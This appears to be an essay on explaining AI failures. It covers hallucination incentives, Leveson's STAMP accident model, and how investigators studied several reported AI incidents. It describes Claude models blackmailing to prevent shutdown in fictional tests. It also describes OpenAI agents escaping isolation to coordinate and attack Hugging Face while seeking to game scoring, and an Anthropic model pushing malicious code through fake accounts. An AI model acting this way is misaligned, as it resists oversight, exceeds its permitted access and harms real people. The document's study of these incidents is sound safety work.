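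Developers train base models further, partly to reduce hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues attribute the hallucinations that remain to tests that reward guessing. If a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

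*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) added an experiment with four leading models. Each model answered 4,326 factual questions twice and withheld its answer if the two attempts disagreed. This reduced errors but lowered accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The same procedure raised Gemini's score from 0.46 to 0.55 when the instructions stated the scoring rule and a wrong answer lost as many points as a right answer gained. Accuracy scores can therefore discourage developers from adopting a method that reduces errors. The experiment didn't test whether such scores had made the models guess more. That would require developing otherwise similar models under different scoring rules. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Why language models hallucinate*, says that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations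 but encourage guessing.

### A rate and a particular error

When Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. His birthday is in the autumn. The theorem helps explain why models often get such dates wrong, but not why the second answer was 15 June rather than 3 July. Explaining that would require the probabilities in that run and the random choice among them. Similarly, the proof that a single threshold unit can't compute XOR shows that it must get some input wrong, but not which one. The theorem about birthdays is also weaker than that proof, because it applies only to calibrated models, and DeepSeek-V3 had gone through further training that can upset calibration.

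Counting the facts that appear only once in the training data doesn't fully explain even the rate of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge in the 2026 paper that models often invent book and article references, although most real references probably appear many times in the training data. They suggest that neural networks represent such information poorly. That may be true, but then the count doesn't reliably predict where hallucinations will be common.

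Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, argue that calibration isn't the essential condition. In the framework of the 2023 paper, they prove that a model is very likely to hallucinate if it gives any probability to statements outside its training data, which they call innovation. Giving up calibration would therefore not by itself prevent hallucination in a model that still says new things. But the proof assumes that, given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. That assumption is reasonable for birthdays but much less so for arithmetic, where a model can work out sums it has never seen.

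Other evidence suggests that missing facts are only part of the problem. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, examined nine models trained to follow instructions. In 16% to 47% of wrong answers, the model had given a probability of at least 0.2 to first tokens that fit the right answer. The share of such errors rose with model size.

They can also explain particular errors. In one case the right answer was St Basil's Cathedral, and the model split that answer's probability among several openings, including "Saint" (0.244), "C" (0.131) and "St" (0.115). The openings of the right answer totalled about 0.50, but the model output "Mos", as in "Moscow", because it had the highest probability of any single opening (0.312).

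However, in about four-fifths of the cases that Yeom and colleagues counted, the model began with a token that fitted the right answer and then went wrong, for instance by answering "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". A high probability for "Adam" doesn't show that the model favoured "Adam Smith", so the figure of 16% to 47% probably overstates how often it had the right answer available.

### Changing what a model learns from

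Attribution methods estimate what a model would have done after different training, but researchers can also train the alternative model and observe its behaviour. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) did this in *Teaching Claude Why* to study why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional tests to prevent a shutdown. They considered three explanations. Safety training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, other training might have generalised badly, or safety training, which consisted mostly of ordinary chats, might have left a gap, so that the models fell back on what they had learned from stories about AI. They favour the third explanation.

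Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 further training on various datasets and measured how often it misbehaved across tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Further training | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| 30 million tokens of an AI behaving well in similar situations | 15% |
| About the same amount, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | about 3% |
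| 85 million tokens of the same kind | about 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | about 1% |
| The same advice without a final rewrite of the answers | 19% |

The AI avoided misbehaving in both of the 30-million-token datasets, so the difference between 15% and 3% must come from something else in the answers. Kutasov and colleagues think it was the reasoning. They got similar results when they repeated some of the comparisons with 8,000 transcripts in each dataset, so the number of examples doesn't explain the difference. But instructions that produce more ethical reasoning may also change an answer's length or tone, and the final rewrite could have improved the advice in several ways. The experiments show that the behaviour depends on how the answers are written, but they are weaker evidence that it depends on the reasons the answers give.

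The models may have originally picked up the blackmail from fiction. Two findings are consistent with this. In another experiment, training on stories about well-behaved AIs, together with documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more in one test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. But training that reduces a behaviour doesn't necessarily show what caused it. Similarly, Hase and colleagues found that successfully editing a fact in a model doesn't show where the model stores it. Training a model from the start without the fiction would test the explanation more directly.

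The case against the other two explanations is weaker. Kutasov and colleagues reject them partly because misbehaviour continued to fall during further reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good responses. But this training used tasks aimed at making the model harmless, so the result is poor evidence about the effects of training on other tasks, such as coding.

Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of the original tests, though its weights and training history were the same in all of them. To explain why it misbehaved in one run and not another, we have to look at the prompts and at what happened during the runs.

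## Explaining incidents involving AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that works through a long task by running commands, reading the results and choosing the next step. Prompts and runs are much harder to examine when a run lasts for days and involves other software, other models and people. When an agent does something its developers didn't want, investigators may have both a record of events and a description of the system where they happened. Safety engineers have long disagreed about whether the events or the system explains an accident.

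### Leveson's case against chains of events

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that accident investigators rely too heavily on chains of events. In one of her examples, moisture corrodes a steel tank, the weakened tank bursts under normal pressure, and the fragments injure people nearby. The chain suggests precautions, such as using stainless steel or keeping people away from the tank, but it doesn't show why nobody had taken them.

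A chain of events also has to start somewhere, and Leveson thinks the choice of starting point is largely arbitrary because we can always ask what caused the first event. Investigators often stop at an operator's mistake because it is familiar and has an obvious remedy, or they stop where their information runs out.

Her more serious complaint is that a chain of events can leave out long-standing failures of control. In 1984, water entered a storage tank at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and the resulting gas leak killed thousands of people. On one account, workers had washed out pipes without first inserting a disc to hold back the water. But the tank's refrigeration was switched off, and other safety equipment was out of use. Leveson argues that with the plant in this state, something else would have set off an accident if the pipe washing had not.

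Some accidents happen even though every component does what its designers specified, so no broken part starts a chain of failures. The Mars Polar Lander probably crashed in 1999 because its software treated a jolt from the unfolding legs as a landing and shut off the engines too early.

### Constraints, control loops and feedback

Leveson's alternative, called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a problem of control. An investigator who uses it works roughly as follows:

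1. State the safety constraints, the conditions that the system must maintain to avoid harm. For a test of AI agents, one might be that no agent can reach computers outside the test.
2. Identify who or what enforces each constraint, from regulators and managers down to software.
3. Describe each control loop. A controller acts on a process, receives feedback about the result, and uses it to update its own model of the process before acting again.
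4. Find where control failed. Perhaps nobody took a necessary action, or someone took an unsafe one, took the right one at the wrong time, or stopped too soon.
5. Ask why those actions seemed reasonable at the time, given the feedback available and the controller's model of the process.

A household thermostat is a simple control loop. If it hangs in a draught, it may keep the heater on in a room that is already too warm, even though both the thermostat and the heater are working properly. This explanation is structural because it cites the thermostat's location, but each activation of the heater is an event.

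Critics often object that STAMP finds too many contributing factors and gives no way to rank them. The analysis will include almost anyone who could have prevented the accident and didn't, from the engineer who set a permission to the official who set a regulator's budget. Leveson doesn't want a ranking, because she thinks the search for a main cause encourages investigators to stop early and assign blame. Doing without a ranking is reasonable if an organisation can fix everything, but most have to choose which factors to address.

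Asking what would have happened otherwise doesn't always show which failure to repair first. If any one of five safeguards would have stopped an accident, the accident depended on the failure of all five, so this test ranks them equally. Leveson's argument about Bhopal suggests that it is better to rank repairs by how many *other* accidents each would prevent, though we can't learn that from the record of a single accident.

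### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The main independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for a total of six days. They studied about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged.

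In the test, ExploitGym, each agent must break into a piece of software through a specified weakness and retrieve data as proof. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in parallel and meant to keep them isolated from one another. But the agents all installed software from the same package repository and found that they could leave messages there.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 June | An agent gains administrator access to the repository, where agents are already leaving messages |
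| 4–6 July | Heavy traffic from agents causes an outage; OpenAI investigates and replaces the repository, erasing the messages |
| 7 July | OpenAI approves a restart and begins new runs |
| 8 July | An agent with an impossible task starts the main message board |
| 10 July | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials |
| 11 July | Agents gain access to Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds join the attack |
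| 12 July | Many agents stop at the same moment, including the main coordinators |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the rest |

About 1,200 agents used the board, and roughly 700 took part in the attack. METR could often trace a message to the agent that wrote it and to others that acted on it. For example, 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with a single coordinator. Claims about production require this kind of evidence, because it connects one event to the next.

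The record has weaknesses, though none seems likely to change the main sequence of events. METR had to reconstruct the times of individual actions. Many transcripts lacked small sections, and about 7% contained entries that agents had faked, apparently as small tests. METR also relied on AI agents to read most of the material. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR can't rule out that they misled the investigators. The record also doesn't show why so many agents stopped at once on 12 July.

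### Conditions behind the attack

METR also describes lasting conditions that contributed. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be broken into through the specified weakness, and METR says impossible tasks led agents to look for ways to cheat. The shared repository let them find one another. Some agents had budgets that let them run for days, long enough to organise large projects.

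Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the data they were supposed to retrieve. They didn't submit it, because they had concluded from a paper about ExploitGym that a second check of their transcripts would reject answers obtained in the wrong way. METR believes that OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting what they had. They then attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scoring worked. The attack therefore depended on their mistaken view of the scoring, not on the scoring rule that OpenAI used.

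The evidence for these conditions is weaker than the evidence for the sequence of events. The agents' written reasoning supports the claims about impossible tasks and scoring, and the messages did pass through the shared repository. But METR's transcripts came almost entirely from agents that had used the board or taken part in the intrusion, so METR couldn't estimate from them how often agents with solvable tasks behaved the same way. METR also couldn't rerun the main model under other conditions, because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident.

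Even the shared board may not have been necessary. Agents had started another one in a different part of the repository five hours earlier, and some exchanged files through outside services. This raises the familiar problem of preemption, because the main board carried most of the messages that organised the attack, but another might have taken its place if nobody had started it.

The board also complicates the distinction between events and structure. Its creation on 8 July was an event, but by 11 July it was a lasting arrangement with its own conventions and coordinators. New agents found it in place on arrival, which helps explain why they joined the attack so quickly. Running the small network never changes its weights, whereas these agents built part of the structure that explains what later agents did.

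Leveson's complaint about arbitrary starting points applies here too. OpenAI chose to start the investigation period on 26 June because an agent first gained administrator access that day, but agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the training that led to this behaviour and the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards. At OpenAI's request, it included the question of whether ExploitGym had contributed. Much of what METR says about standing conditions is in its answer to that question, so its list of conditions partly reflects which questions the two organisations agreed on.

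### Replaying an incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, also had an incident that month. It was testing whether agents with open internet access and some safety filters switched off could solve a cybersecurity challenge. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. According to the trade publication Cyber Daily, AISI had set up the tasks incorrectly, so they had no apparent solution.

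In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, submitted malicious code to a stranger's open-source project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The attempt failed, and AISI knows of no real-world harm.

During the run, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. It may have attacked them because it thought they were simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the run from just before the model submitted the malicious code.

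On long tasks, a model periodically replaces its history with a summary and continues from it. The AISI researchers edited this summary, gave it back to the model, and let the task continue for up to 50 turns. A separate system simulated the results of the model's commands, so nothing reached the internet.

They first replaced words such as "personas" with neutral ones. Then they added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer's account was older than the exercise, that the project had no real connection with the task, that the maintainer was out of scope, and that an attack would affect real people. They ran 25 replays with no clarifications, 25 with two, and so on up to 16.

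The clarifications made no difference to how often Mythos 5 continued the attack, counting preparation as continuing. With all 16 clarifications, it continued in all 25 replays, though this is compatible with a true stopping rate of up to about 11% at 95% confidence. But when the researchers asked it directly, about four clarifications were enough for it to answer, more often than not, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person.

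Mythos 5 continued in only 3 of 25 replays when Järviniemi and colleagues added a section to the summary stating that the maintainers were real, that the model must not attack them, and that it should undo what it had already done. The clarifications had already covered the facts, so the instructions probably caused the change.

They also gave the summaries to other models. Across ten models, the models continued the attack in 42% of replays, but Claude Opus 5.5 never did. Since the text was the same, the differences between models must come from their weights, chance, or differences in how the models were run. There are therefore two good explanations of why Mythos 5 continued rather than stopping. The lack of a prohibition in its summary explains why it behaved differently from the same model under a prohibition, and its training explains why it behaved differently from Opus 5.5.

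The team built 100 other simulated scenarios to see whether the behaviour was limited to one case. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs, compared with 32% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 8% or less for each of the other six models. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret because in 89% of its runs, its reasoning included a statement that the results of its commands were fabricated.

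### What a replay can't recover

In a replay, investigators hold some facts fixed, change others, and measure how often the outcome recurs. This estimates how the outcome depends on the altered facts over many runs. The original run happened once, with particular wording, random choices and real replies from the internet. What caused the outcome was something that happened in that run, which may differ from what happens in most replays.

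An outcome can still occur when its original cause is removed, as in the small network with a backup unit. Mythos 5 may have attacked in the original run *because* it had labelled the maintainer a persona, even though it also attacks without that label. When the label is removed, a different justification could lead to the attack.

The replays contain some evidence of such replacement. As the attack went on, Mythos 5 became more likely to say, when asked, that the maintainer was simulated, even with all 16 clarifications in its summary. In 18 of 25 replays, an AI judge found that the command results were evidence against any link between the maintainer and the exercise. It found that they supported a link in only one replay. Mythos 5 often cited a file showing that the project used an AI coding assistant, though human programmers commonly use them. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated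 reasoning". They suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its task, but they had no access to the training and describe their evidence as indirect.

We could look for the original cause in the reasoning the model wrote during the run. This reasoning is closer to a trace than any replay is, but the researchers acknowledge that it is unclear how to verify it. It also comes from the same model whose justifications they found unreliable.

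The replays also began after Mythos 5 had chosen to go through the maintainer's project, opened an account and posted a misleading message. The results therefore show whether it would carry on, but not why it took this route. The researchers also didn't vary the faulty task, so they can't say whether a solvable one would have prevented the attack. The original runs give one clue about how far the setting determined the outcome. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unauthorised actions in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs and none in the other 34.

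### Why newer models behaved better

Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model they tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two disagree about whether Anthropic's newer models did better because of improved training or because they more often recognise that they are being evaluated.

AISI's researchers don't rule out better training as an explanation, but they say they can't be confident in it. In the 100 scenarios, Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the newer models did so far more often. Because both conduct and test awareness change from one model to another, comparing models can't separate the effect of better training from that of test awareness. To separate them, someone would have to suppress a model's recognition of the test,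 perhaps by changing its activations, and rerun the same scenarios.

Other incidents suggest that the problem isn't limited to AISI's test. In September 2026 Anthropic assessed several cases from its own cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the internet. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic found Mythos 5's reasoning had a similar bias towards treating targets as simulated. Because the incidents have different histories, this bias is more likely to come from something they share, such as the model's training, than from the details of either test.

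### Assigning responsibility and preventing a recurrence

To hold someone responsible for an event, we need to know what they did and what they knew at the time. According to the record of the Hugging Face attack, for instance, OpenAI approved a restart three days after traffic from agents caused an outage. Whether that was careless depends on what its staff understood about the repository at the time, which METR did not investigate. A list of actions is also not enough to settle responsibility, because a person can be responsible for leaving a dangerous arrangement in place.

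Replays have little bearing on who did what. Even if Mythos 5 would almost always have continued the attack, the original attack was still its doing, just as Billy's rock doesn't excuse Suzy. It makes less sense to single out one of OpenAI's agents, because about 95% of the agents involved were copies of one model, and if the one that started the board hadn't, another copy could well have.

Prevention depends more on what would happen in other runs. On 6 July, after work on the flaw that had given agents administrator access, OpenAI replaced the repository, which removed the messages. But agents could leave messages with only ordinary permission to install software, and within two days they were doing so again. In Leveson's terms, the outage had provided feedback, but the constraint that agents must not communicate was still not being enforced.

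Explicit prohibitions are an easy remedy to add. According to Cyber Daily, AISI said it had not previously been clear that models with alignment training needed them. The replays suggest that prohibitions help a great deal, but agents still attacked in 12% of the 25 replays that included one. At that rate, about 120 of 1,000 agents in the same position would attack.

Changing the training might be more effective if investigators knew which part to change. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether a developer's planned fixes would address the cause. METR could not answer these questions from its investigation at OpenAI, nor could AISI from its replays.

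AISI (2026) argues that a test environment should prevent harm even when a model misbehaves. Such an environment would be the strongest kind of causal constraint, since nothing the agent did could produce the outcome. But OpenAI also meant its agents to be isolated, so one has to check whether a constraint holds. According to AISI's technical report, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the unauthorised activity in AISI's own incident ran from 25 to 28 July. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of its security team noticing unusual data leaving its systems on the 28th, but this feedback had taken up to three days to arrive.
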